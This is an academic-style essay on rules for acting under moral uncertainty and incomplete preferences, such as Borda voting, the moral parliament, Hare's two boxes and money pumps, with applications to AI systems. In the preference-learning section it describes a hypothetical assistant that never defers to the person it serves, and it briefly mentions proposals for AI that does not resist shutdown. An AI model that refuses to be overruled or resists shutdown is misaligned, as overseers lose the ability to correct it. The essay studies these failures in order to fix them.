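The worst-case rule makes most sense in a game against an opponent who will choose the weighting that hurts us most. Troffaes observes that the worst-case choice is then the best we can do. No such opponent sets the weights when they are morally unsettled, so wanting a compromise is a better reason to choose action 5, although someone who wants a compromise could ask for it directly. Troffaes also reports that Teddy Seidenfeld, who compared the rule with E-admissibility, argued against using the worst-case rule in sequential decisions, where new information can make us abandon a plan that looked best at the start.

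### How an unchosen option changes the answer

Minimax regret can reverse its choice between two actions when a third is added. Suppose first that only actions 3 and 5 are available.

- When w is 0.28, action 5 leads by 0.07, which is action 3's largest regret.
- When w is 0.70, action 3 leads by 0.35, which is action 5's largest regret.

The rule selects action 3. If action 2 is added, which scores 2.88 when w is 0.28, action 3's largest regret rises to 0.60 and action 5's to 0.53, so the rule selects action 5 instead. The scores of actions 3 and 5 haven't changed, and the rule doesn't select action 2.

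A defender could reply that action 2 is relevant because it shows how much we might lose by neglecting theory two. That is reasonable if we care about missed opportunities for their own sake. But if we only want to know whether action 3 is better than action 5, it is hard to see why action 2 should matter. The problem is worse for an AI system that generates its own options, because adding a third option could change its verdict on the other two.

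### Following the likeliest theory

Philosophers have also designed rules specifically for moral theories. The simplest is to follow the theory we have the most credence in. This rule needs only our credences and that theory's recommendation, so it doesn't require a common scale for comparing theories.

MacAskill and colleagues test it on a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely. The table shows her credence in three theories and how each ranks her options.

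| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| A deontological theory, based on duties | 31% | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If Julia follows the likeliest theory, she convicts. But the other two theories, with a combined credence of 65 per cent, rank conviction last, and all three rank a retrial first or second. The rule uses only the likeliest theory's top choice, even though that theory leads by just one percentage point.

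The result can also depend on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. Each version then has only 9 per cent, so a rule of following the most likely theory requires this person to act on egoism, even when all ten versions of utilitarianism condemn the act.

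If the likeliest theory doesn't rank every pair of options, the rule may return more than one action. MacAskill and colleagues count an option as permissible on a theory when the theory ranks nothing above it. A theory that doesn't rank the hospital's A+ and B against each other therefore permits both, and the hospital needs a tie-break.

### Borda voting

A rule that uses each theory's whole ranking does better in Julia's case. MacAskill and colleagues compare theories to voters whose votes count in proportion to our credence in them. Under Borda voting, an option's score from each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply these scores by the credences and add them up:

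- **Convict:** 0.35 × 2 − 0.34 × 2 − 0.31 × 2 = −0.60
- **Retrial:** 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68
- **Acquit:** −0.35 × 2 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.31 × 2 = −0.08

A retrial wins clearly. It also wins a head-to-head vote against each alternative, since theories with 65 per cent of the credence rank it above conviction and theories with 69 per cent rank it above acquittal. Head-to-head votes sometimes produce a cycle instead of a winner, but each option's Borda score is a single number, so the scores always give a complete and transitive ranking of a fixed set of options.

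Borda voting needs no scores, so it also works for theories that only rank actions. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is probably such a theory. It ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger.

A drawback of Borda voting, as of minimax regret, is that its choice depends on which other options are available. Suppose we give 60 per cent credence to a theory that ranks X above Y and 40 per cent to one that ranks Y above X. X wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Now add Z, a slightly worse version of Y that both theories rank just below it. Y's score rises to 0.8 and X's only to 0.4, so Y wins, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

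Borda voting also mishandles gaps in a theory's ranking. Suppose we are certain of a theory that ranks A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both. A+ has one option below it and scores 1, A has one above it and scores −1, and B scores 0. The scores place B between the other two, although the theory doesn't rank it against either. The hospital would adopt A+ over B only because A+ beats A. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the problem in their discussion of voting by considering only theories with complete rankings.

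### What the rules say about dinner

Rankings alone don't show how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would benefit most from the pie and least from the curry.

| Theory | Credence | Permitted meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pie |
| Pigs' welfare counts too, but clams' is negligible | 30% | Linguine |
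| All animals' welfare counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

If Kira follows the most likely theory, she orders the pie. If she chooses the meal most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which is permitted by theories with a combined credence of 50 per cent. The second rule doesn't depend on how theories are counted, because it adds together the credences of, say, ten versions of utilitarianism that permit the same meal. When a theory has a gap, the rule also counts the theory's full credence towards each option it permits, just as it would for a tie.

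Neither rule considers how much is at stake under each theory. Under the theory that counts only human welfare, the choice affects little more than Kira's enjoyment. Under the other theories, choosing the pie is wrong because it leads to a pig's death or because it breaks an absolute rule. Newberry and Ord think maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, which involves neither animal deaths nor pork.

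Maximising expected choiceworthiness can take account of such differences, but it requires exact scores on a common scale, which is more information than the other rules here need. It works like the midpoint rule, except that our credences set the weight. If a theory has gaps, the rule may not return a single action unless we choose one completion, and choosing one adds comparisons that the theory lacks.

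### The moral parliament

The moral parliament seeks a compromise through bargaining. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and we do what the parliament decides.

Newberry and Ord tentatively propose the following procedure:

1. The delegates bargain. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or suggest new options.
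2. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.
3. The option with the most votes wins, without a lottery.

The delegates' false belief about the lottery gives everyone a reason to compromise. Even a large majority would expect to lose sometimes, so it has an incentive to offer small groups something they can accept. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win.

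They also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that expected choiceworthiness can't. For example, delegates who dislike extremes might agree on action 5, which expected choiceworthiness never selects while actions 2 and 3 are available, whatever the weighting. Whether that counts for or against the parliament depends on whether a lottery between actions 2 and 3 gives us reason to reject action 5, which was disputed earlier.

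Delegates promote only their own theory, so the parliament needs no common scale, and a theory can't gain overall influence by assigning high stakes to every decision. A theory with a gap causes fewer problems here than in a weighted average. A delegate whose theory leaves A+ and B unranked would oppose A and have no reason to favour either A+ or B over the other, so the other delegates would decide between them. But if every theory had the same gap, the delegates would have nothing to bargain about.

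The parliament's main weakness is that nobody can calculate the result without knowing how the bargaining would go. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. The parliament can also produce cycles across separate decisions. One remedy is to negotiate all of life's choices at once, but they accept that this would be too complex to give practical guidance.

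### From rules to working agents

An early attempt to build a morally uncertain agent also relied on bargaining. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) trained agents in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. In its first method, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed voting budget. At every step, each learner votes for or against the available actions, which uses up part of its budget. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted vote total.

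The learners came to vote tactically. A learner whose theory ranks X slightly above Y may put all its votes on X, so an action that no theory ranks first can't win even if it is the best compromise. Raising the stakes for one theory doesn't increase its influence, because its learner has no reason to save votes when the stakes are low. Training often failed to reach a stable result. The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores, after equalising their variance. Both methods assume that every theory scores every action in every situation, which rules out gaps.

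A more recent planner needs neither credences nor a common scale. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, build on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which asks how a decision would look from each of its possible outcomes. The planner first discards dominated plans. It then looks for outcomes that would give us grounds to criticise the decision. An outcome counts against a plan under a given theory if two things are true:

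- Another plan could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standards.
- That other plan also looked better by those standards when we made the decision.

A company that funds a promising drug and fails has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable at the time. For each plan, the planner adds up, across theories, the probability that the plan ends in an outcome that counts against it. It selects the plan with the lowest total and can use cost to break ties.

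Kolker and colleagues tested it on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simulation, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying every ten minutes without insulin, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance without hers. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's. When the two have equal priority, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a total of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing raises the total to 0.237 but doesn't change the plan. If Carla's welfare takes strict priority, Hal waits at home.

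The total can warn of a dilemma. A total of zero means that no theory has grounds to criticise the plan, while a higher total means that even the selected plan is open to criticism. The worst-case and midpoint rules don't provide this information. The method also avoids the lottery dispute by excluding randomised plans, which Kolker and colleagues consider arguably unacceptable in ethics.

As with minimax regret, however, options the planner doesn't select can affect its choice. Suppose the outcomes of our six actions are certain and the two theories have equal priority. If only actions 3 and 5 are available, they tie because each has one theory against it. If we add action 2, theory two counts against both, while theory one still counts only against action 5, so action 5 now has two theories against it and drops out. Any compromise that no theory ranks first has the same disadvantage.

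The formal definition requires each theory's preferences to be transitive but doesn't explicitly require them to be complete, so a theory could leave two outcomes unranked. Neither outcome would then count against the other. The same happens when two outcomes are equally good, so the total can't distinguish unranked outcomes from equally good ones. Kolker and colleagues also recommend the current algorithm only for small problems, because they expect its running time to grow exponentially. Hal's problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time.

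### When averaging overrules every theory

If every theory scores one action above another, so does any weighted average that uses the same weights for both. Such an average therefore satisfies the weak Pareto principle, which is also one of Arrow's conditions. Szabo and Modgil (2025) show in *Accounting for Context* that the principle can fail if we adjust our credences to the context separately for each action.

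In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients will need if a military blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot gives 60 per cent credence to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40 per cent to two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere.

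| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Average with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average with adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, and so does the ordinary average. But the robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on them, and then rescale the credences for each room so that they add up to 1. Both theories rely on predictions for the left room, so the reductions cancel out. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism uses a simple rule about saving lives and keeps its full credence. Its share rises to about 87 per cent, and the method selects the right room.

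Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. They illustrate it with admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where departments admitted women at higher rates than men but the university as a whole didn't, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. They think the violation isn't necessarily a fault and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

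The robot's choice may well be sensible. Both theories favour the left room because of the same doubtful prediction about the blockade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the adjustment leaves the left room's score at 2.2, as if the prediction were reliable, and instead raises the right room's score by giving more weight to the theory that rates it highly. It also compares the two rooms under different weightings, as interval dominance does. A more direct approach would use the same credences for both rooms and account for the doubtful prediction by lowering the left room's scores or replacing them with a range. The right room could still win, but only if at least one theory no longer scored it below the left room.

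## Risky choices and sequences of choices

In the examples so far, each action had a known outcome and the hospital chose only once. Gaps in a ranking cause further problems when chance affects the outcome, or when one choice follows another.

### Hare's two boxes

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) presents a puzzle about gaps in a ranking and risk. You can't rank prize A against prize B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two closed boxes. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar, and you see the dollar go into the right-hand box. You may take one box.

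| | The coin put A in the right box | The coin put B in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the right box** | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| **Take the left box** | B | A |

You may clearly take the right box, but may you take the left one? Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, set out Hare's arguments on both sides. There are two against taking the left box:

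- The dollar is a reason to take the right box, and you know of no reason to take the left one.
- Suppose instead that a single closed box contains A or B, and you can take it with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar. Your chances of each outcome are the same as in the two-box case, so you should take the dollar there too.

The main argument for allowing either box is that you would have no preference if you could look inside, whichever way the coin had landed. You would be choosing between A with a dollar and B, or between B with a dollar and A. If you know that you would have no preference once fully informed, it seems reasonable to have none now.

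### Comparing by weighting or by outcome

The two sides differ in how they compare the boxes. Suppose theory one scores A at 10 and B at 0, theory two scores A at 0 and B at 10, and the dollar adds 1 under both. Let w, the weight on theory one, be anything from 0 to 1. The boxes' expected scores are then:

- **Right box:** ½(10w + 1) + ½(10(1 − w) + 1) = 6
- **Left box:** ½ × 10(1 − w) + ½ × 10w = 5

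The right box leads by 1 under every weighting, so interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all rule out the left box. Hare's preferred theory, prospectism, also rules it out. Prospectism permits an action only if it has the highest expected score on some completion of your preferences, and every completion ranks a prize with a dollar above the same prize without one.

We get a different answer if we compare the outcomes separately for each result of the coin toss. If A is in the right box, the right box is better only when w is above 0.45. If B is in the right box, the right box is better only when w is below 0.55. In neither case is the right box better under every weighting, so however the coin landed, its contents are not better than the left's.

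But no single weighting favours the left box whichever way the toss lands. To defend choosing it case by case, we have to use a low w for one result and a high w for the other. Someone who thinks the gap is real, and not just uncertainty about the right weighting, may see nothing wrong with using different weightings.

### Must you take the dollar?

Bales and colleagues think you may take either box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, however things turn out, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative.

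One reply to the first argument for the dollar uses another pair of boxes. Your house has burnt down, and a charity put a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other. It also added a dollar to the right-hand box and, if its coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right box** | Suit voucher, suit and dollar | Casual voucher and dollar |
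| **Left box** | Casual voucher and suit | Suit voucher |

You can't rank the vouchers, but you would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything else in the table, so the left-hand box is the better choice. Yet both boxes give you the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar. If you counted the dollar as a separate reason, you would choose the wrong box.

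This is a good objection to the first argument but not to the second, because in the second the two boxes don't offer matching chances of whole outcomes. Only the left box can contain the best combination.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's verdict depends on the coin being fair. Suppose A goes into the right box only if a die lands on six. The left box then has a five-in-six chance of containing A, so it does better on completions that put A far above B. Prospectism now permits either box, although in the single-box case you should take the dollar whatever the odds. If the weightings have limits, the verdict can hold even when the odds are slightly uneven. With the scores above, the right box leads under every weighting as long as its chance of containing A is between 45 and 55 per cent.

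In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield defended the permission to take either box by appealing to the value of what you actually end up with. You know that the right box won't give you anything better, she argued, so you don't have to prefer it. Ralf Bader disagreed in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Stochastic dominance says, roughly, that you should prefer a gamble if it gives you the same chances of better outcomes, and Bader argued that this applies even when some outcomes can't be compared.

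In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) also defend taking the dollar. They first reply to the argument from full information. Suppose two bets both give you A, but one adds a dollar on heads and the other adds a dollar on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you will prefer one bet, but before the toss you should be indifferent. So you can't always adopt now the attitude you know you would have later.

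One can answer the appeal to final outcomes by looking at why we value those outcomes. Suppose the prizes are careers, and law pays better while poetry is more fulfilling. The two boxes then offer the same expected fulfilment, but the right box offers a dollar more in expected pay, so nothing you care about favours the left box overall.

Their positive argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison, which is worse than either fruit in every way. They assume that we are indifferent between "apple on heads, poison on tails" and "poison on heads, apple on tails", and likewise with the orange in place of the apple. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

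| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping a fruit with the poison. By the sure-thing principle, we should ignore states where two gambles have the same outcome, so each swap leaves us indifferent. By transitivity, we are also indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These differ only by swapping the apple and the orange in the first two states, so that swap doesn't matter either, even though we can't rank the fruits.

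We can apply this to Hare's boxes. Swapping the two prizes in the left-hand box doesn't make it better or worse. Adding a dollar to the swapped version turns it into the right-hand box and improves it however the coin lands. The right-hand box is therefore better than the left-hand one.

Critics are most likely to question the premise that one should be indifferent to a swap with the poison, because it resembles the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this premise involves no incomparable outcomes, so anyone who rejects it must give up almost all reasoning from chances. This makes the case for the dollar stronger, although a defender of the left box can still reject the sure-thing principle.

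They also show that a stricter version of the case-by-case method fails. Bales and colleagues suggest that an action is required if it is never worse than its rival and sometimes better. If three gambles each give an equal chance of A+, A and B, this principle can rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The world leader's three policies produced the same kind of cycle, with moral theories in place of states. Competitiveness avoids the cycle because it permits actions but never requires them.

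Other results suggest that no theory of risk will fit every intuition about gaps. Doody (2022), in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, proves that several independently plausible constraints on such a theory can't all hold. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparability itself. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, two principles conflict if some values are incomparable. The first, negative dominance, is that a lottery can be better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people a clearly better prospect and everyone else an equally good one.

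Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday with a gamble that gives an even chance of a job at $100,000 with 55 days or one at $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you may well prefer the first job, even if you can't rank it against either outcome.

### Losing by permissible steps

Suppose the hospital has adopted A+. In March it may switch to B, since neither policy is better. In June it may switch from B to A for the same reason. If it makes both switches, it ends up with A, which is worse than A+. If it then pays a small amount to return to A+, it can repeat the cycle and lose money each time. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

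The example shows that choosing any maximal option at each step is not enough to avoid a loss. Ties don't cause this problem. If B were equal to A+, B would be better than A, so the hospital would refuse the second switch.

The hospital in the example does not have to lose, since it could refuse either switch. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump "forcing" only if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. This pump is non-forcing, and it is an unreliable way to exploit an agent because the agent may stop after the first trade.

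The hospital could protect itself from a loss by switching only to a policy that is better than its current one. But if it starts with A and can get A+ only by switching to B first, it would refuse B and miss the gain from A+.

### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes instead that an agent should never settle for an option worse than one it has turned down. The hospital may still switch from A+ to B, but it must then refuse A. Under a companion policy, the agent also never settles for an option worse than one it will be able to get later. A hospital that starts with A and can foresee both switches will therefore go through B to reach A+.

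Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable from there and chooses one that no other such plan previously beat. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule avoid sure losses and don't miss sure gains, including in a broad class of cases with uncertain outcomes. The agent uses the rule only to choose among options its preferences already allow, so following it never requires taking the worse of two options. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue for the same conclusion, that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

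### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson objects that options you have turned down are sunk costs. When the hospital compares B with A in June, A+ is no longer available, so only the hospital's preference between B and A should matter. On this view, the mistake was giving up A+ in March, when the switch could lead to something worse but nothing better.

This caution blocks the simple money pump but not a forcing one. You start with A and face up to four offers. We assume that a difference of a dollar or two never makes either A or B the better choice.

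| Offer | If you accept | If you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $1 | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | A minus $2 | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | B minus $1 | Keep A |

A cautious agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, neither option is better, so you might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might leave you with B minus $1, which is worse than B, and can't get you anything better than B. You should therefore accept B.
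3. At offer 2, you are in effect choosing between A minus $2 and B, so you might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave you with A minus $2, and can't get you anything better than A minus $1. You should therefore accept and lose a dollar.

Yet you could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete.

Thornley's policy blocks this money pump too. At offer 4, you keep A because B minus $1 is worse than the B you already refused. At offer 2, you refuse again because A minus $2 is worse than the A minus $1 you refused. Turning down the first offer can then lead only to A or B, and neither is worse than A minus $1.

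The dispute therefore depends on whether options you have refused may affect what you choose now. Gustafsson is right that refusing A+ in March doesn't make A worse in June. But a designer doesn't have to decide whether rationality allows a system to keep track of refused options before building one that does. Such a system avoids the losses and never chooses the worse of two available options. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. They also cite a newer paper by Gustafsson, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*.

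### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Even if gaps in its preferences are rational, an agent might benefit from removing them. *Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

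John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Once they have given up the vetoes, they act on a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell infer that agents with gaps have an incentive to commit to filling them.

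Thornley replied that the gain comes from replacing a short-sighted rule, since an agent that looks ahead would accept anchovy to reach pepperoni without completing its preferences. A short-sighted agent won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. This seriously limits Thornley's reply, because real systems rarely know all their future options.

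Committing doesn't always help, however. In Thornley's example, an agent must choose between A and B. It is equally likely that choosing B would later lead to A+ or that choosing A would later lead to B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is ½p + ½(1 − p). This is one half whatever p is, so committing to A or to B doesn't reduce it.

Another worry is that remembering refusals will itself fill the gaps. After the hospital has given up A+ for B, it refuses A, just as it would if it ranked B above A. Petersen proves that the agent's initial choice among acceptable outcomes remains arbitrary if no unexpected options appear, and that some gaps always remain even if they do. A commenter objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it still acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against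 water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on why we want the gaps. A system that has chosen B can still tell the hospital that A+ was just as defensible. But Petersen's result may not be enough if we want gaps to affect how a system behaves after it has chosen, as in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

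### Copies without a shared memory

The policy of remembering refusals assumes a single agent with a memory, but an AI system may run as many copies, each handling one conversation without seeing the others. Suppose one copy advises the hospital to switch from A+ to B in March, and another advises it to switch from B to A in June. Each copy has followed the policy, because neither has chosen anything worse than an option it turned down. Yet the hospital has ended up with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with.

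If each copy chooses at random when it faces a gap, both switches happen a quarter of the time, so about 250 of a thousand hospitals that face this sequence would end up with A. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, questions why Gustafsson seems to assume that agents have no memory, but the assumption is true of these copies.

A copy doesn't need to remember the earlier conversations if it can infer what happened in them. For example, a copy that knows it is handling the last of Gustafsson's four offers can infer that earlier copies refused the first three. If a copy can't infer this, the hospital could keep a record of the options it has turned down and show each copy that record. The record would have to describe the options well enough for a new copy to compare them with the current ones, and a false entry could steer the copy's advice.

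Without such a record, the copies need a plan fixed in advance. Under the simplest plan, every copy makes the same choice when it faces the same pair of policies. The copies always choose A+ over A, which leaves four possibilities for the two gaps.

| Choice between A+ and B | Choice between A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | Safe, and the same as ranking B last |
| A+ | B | Safe, and the same as ranking B in the middle |
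| B | B | Safe, and the same as ranking B first |
| B | A | Can lead from A+ to B to A |

All three safe plans match a completion of the hospital's ranking. Copies that follow one of them therefore act as if their preferences were complete, although they can still report the gaps in the ranking. This can happen even if the gaps are not irrational, because copies that see only the two options have no other way to coordinate.

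If they can also see which policy the hospital already has, they can advise keeping it unless the alternative is better. This plan prevents the loss without matching any completion, but it also prevents a hospital from moving from A to A+ through B.

A third plan assigns each hospital a completion at random and has every copy look it up by the hospital's name. Each hospital then gets consistent advice, though the advice may differ between hospitals. The plan must also provide a way to rank policies that nobody had thought of when it was written, so a list of fixed choices would not be enough.

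Hospitals that use different completions can still end up worse off as a group. Suppose one hospital has A+ and its completion ranks B first, while another has B and its completion ranks B last. The first switches to B and the second switches to A. Neither has moved to a worse policy, but together they have gone from A+ and B to B and A. If it doesn't matter which hospital has which policy, they have exchanged A+ for A. The same conflict arises in Hare's puzzle, with the two sides of a coin in place of the two hospitals. Using the same completion everywhere would prevent this loss, as would advising every hospital to keep its current policy unless the alternative is better.

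## Building a system that can tell a gap from a tie

So far we have taken the hospital's partial ranking as given. But an AI system usually has to learn a ranking from people's choices, and those choices may not show where the gaps are. Someone who picks policy B over policy A+ may prefer B, think the two equally good, find them incomparable, or not know which is better.

We can illustrate these possibilities by scoring the hospital's policies on the two values at stake. As before, A+ is the same as A but discharges patients slightly earlier, and B− respects consent very slightly better than A but lets thousands more patients die.

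| Policy | Lives and health | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| A+ | 9.2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| B− | 1 | 4.1 |

### Why forced choices look like mistakes

Annotators, the people who compare answers to train a language model, usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues work out what a model will learn from these choices when the options are incomparable to the person choosing. They model the person as having two utility functions, which correspond to the two columns of scores above. The person puts a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second, then picks the option with the higher total. Because the person has no settled weight, w varies a little from one choice to the next. Its average is t, and a number s controls how close w stays to t.

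Let d₁ and d₂ be option x's leads over option y on the two utilities, with a negative number where y is ahead. The overall lead is d₂ + w(d₁ − d₂). When s is large, the chance that the person picks x is approximately

Φ( [t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] / [τ × |d₁ − d₂|] ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

The numerator is x's average lead, and the denominator measures how much that lead varies. Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. The lead varies most when the two utilities move in opposite directions.

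Suppose an annotator's average weight is 0.5 and s is 25, so τ is 0.1.

- **A+ against A:** A+ is ahead on health and level on consent, so the annotator always picks it.
- **A against B:** The average lead is zero, so the annotator picks each half the time.
- **A+ against B:** A+ has an average lead of 0.1, but the lead varies by about 0.82, so the annotator picks A+ only about 55 per cent of the time.

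A standard learner assumes that people have a single utility function and make random errors of the same typical size in every comparison. Someone who is evenly split between A and B but always picks A+ over A should then nearly always pick A+ over B. This annotator picks B over A+ 45 per cent of the time and so looks error-prone, despite never choosing an option that is worse on both values.

The mistake affects whether an assistant will let people overrule it. Suppose an assistant is certain that the annotator's true utility is the average of the two columns, which gives A+ 6.6 and B 6.5. It expects 6.6 if it adopts A+ itself and about 6.56 (0.55 × 6.6 + 0.45 × 6.5) if it lets the annotator decide, so it never defers. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of a simpler case, in which the person had one utility function and made random errors. An assistant that kept only its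 best estimate of that function never deferred there either.

Their remedy is to let people answer "both" and to have the learner estimate several utilities for each option. In one example, the first option has utilities of 7.25 and 1.79 and the second has 9.47 and 3.05, so a person keeps only the second. A third option has 9.10 and 8.88, lower than the second on one utility and higher on the other, so a person offered those two keeps both. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the learner recovered both utilities, up to changes of scale that preserve their order. The assistant then compares its moves by dominance. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other move dominates deferring to a rational person, even a person whose preferences have gaps.

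The remedy still produces false gaps. A learner given only the order of the options on each utility would leave A and B− unranked, because the order shows that A is better on lives and worse on consent, but not that the difference in lives is enormous.

People may also answer "both" because they can't perceive a difference. Benavoli and colleagues describe this case separately, using a single utility function with a threshold below which the person can't tell two options apart. The small-improvement test helps identify this case if we also ask people to choose between A+ and A. Someone who can't perceive the benefit of the earlier discharge will answer "both" again, while someone torn between two values will pick A+.

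### What a single comparison leaves out

Even an annotator with no gaps can give misleading answers if each question covers only part of what the annotator cares about. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people with several priorities for how an automated rule should behave. Some, such as equality, concern the rule's decisions as a whole.

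Suppose a rule will send each of two food deliveries to either a northern or a southern food bank. A person gives 90 per cent of the weight to equality, which scores 1 if each bank gets one delivery and 0 otherwise. They give the other 10 per cent to the north, where their family lives, and its score is the share of deliveries sent there.

We ask where the first delivery should go. Equality favours whichever region the second delivery isn't going to. We don't specify where the second is going, so the equality reasons for north and south cancel, and family decides. The same happens when we ask about the second delivery. A learner concludes that the person cares only about the north, and it sends both deliveries there. By the person's standards, that rule scores 0.10, while splitting the deliveries would score 0.95.

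Flanigan and Si prove that no number of these one-case comparisons can reveal the weight a person gives to a priority whose reasons cancel in this way. A learner can also misread priorities that do affect the answers. If the person wants the north to receive slightly more than half of the food, each answer may favor the north, and the learner may again send all the food there.

More answer options would not solve this problem, because the person is not torn between the two rules. A better question would describe both deliveries. Similarly, we can ask the hospital's ethics board to compare whole policies, because questions about one patient at a time could miss a concern for fairness between patients.

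### Letting people answer "undecided"

Flanigan and Si cite experiments on kidney allocation by McElfresh and colleagues (2021), in which participants frequently said they were undecided when given that option. McElfresh and colleagues also proposed several models of when people do this, some based on how desirable the options are and others on how much they differ. In experiments by Rosas and colleagues (2019) on whether to sacrifice one person to save others, many participants reported feeling conflicted as they made each judgement.

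Flanigan and Si looked for similar signs in 20 interviews from a later kidney study, in which each participant talked through three choices. They searched the transcripts for hedging, changes of mind and statements of difficulty. Eighteen participants showed at least one such sign, and eight did so on two or more of their three choices. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

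These signs don't show which kind of indecision a person felt. Flanigan and Si separate conflict from indifference by adding up the reasons on each side. Let ω be the weight on a priority and d the first option's lead on it. Then

- r, the total strength of the reasons, is the sum of ω × |d| over all priorities, and
- k, their balance, is the sum of ω × d.

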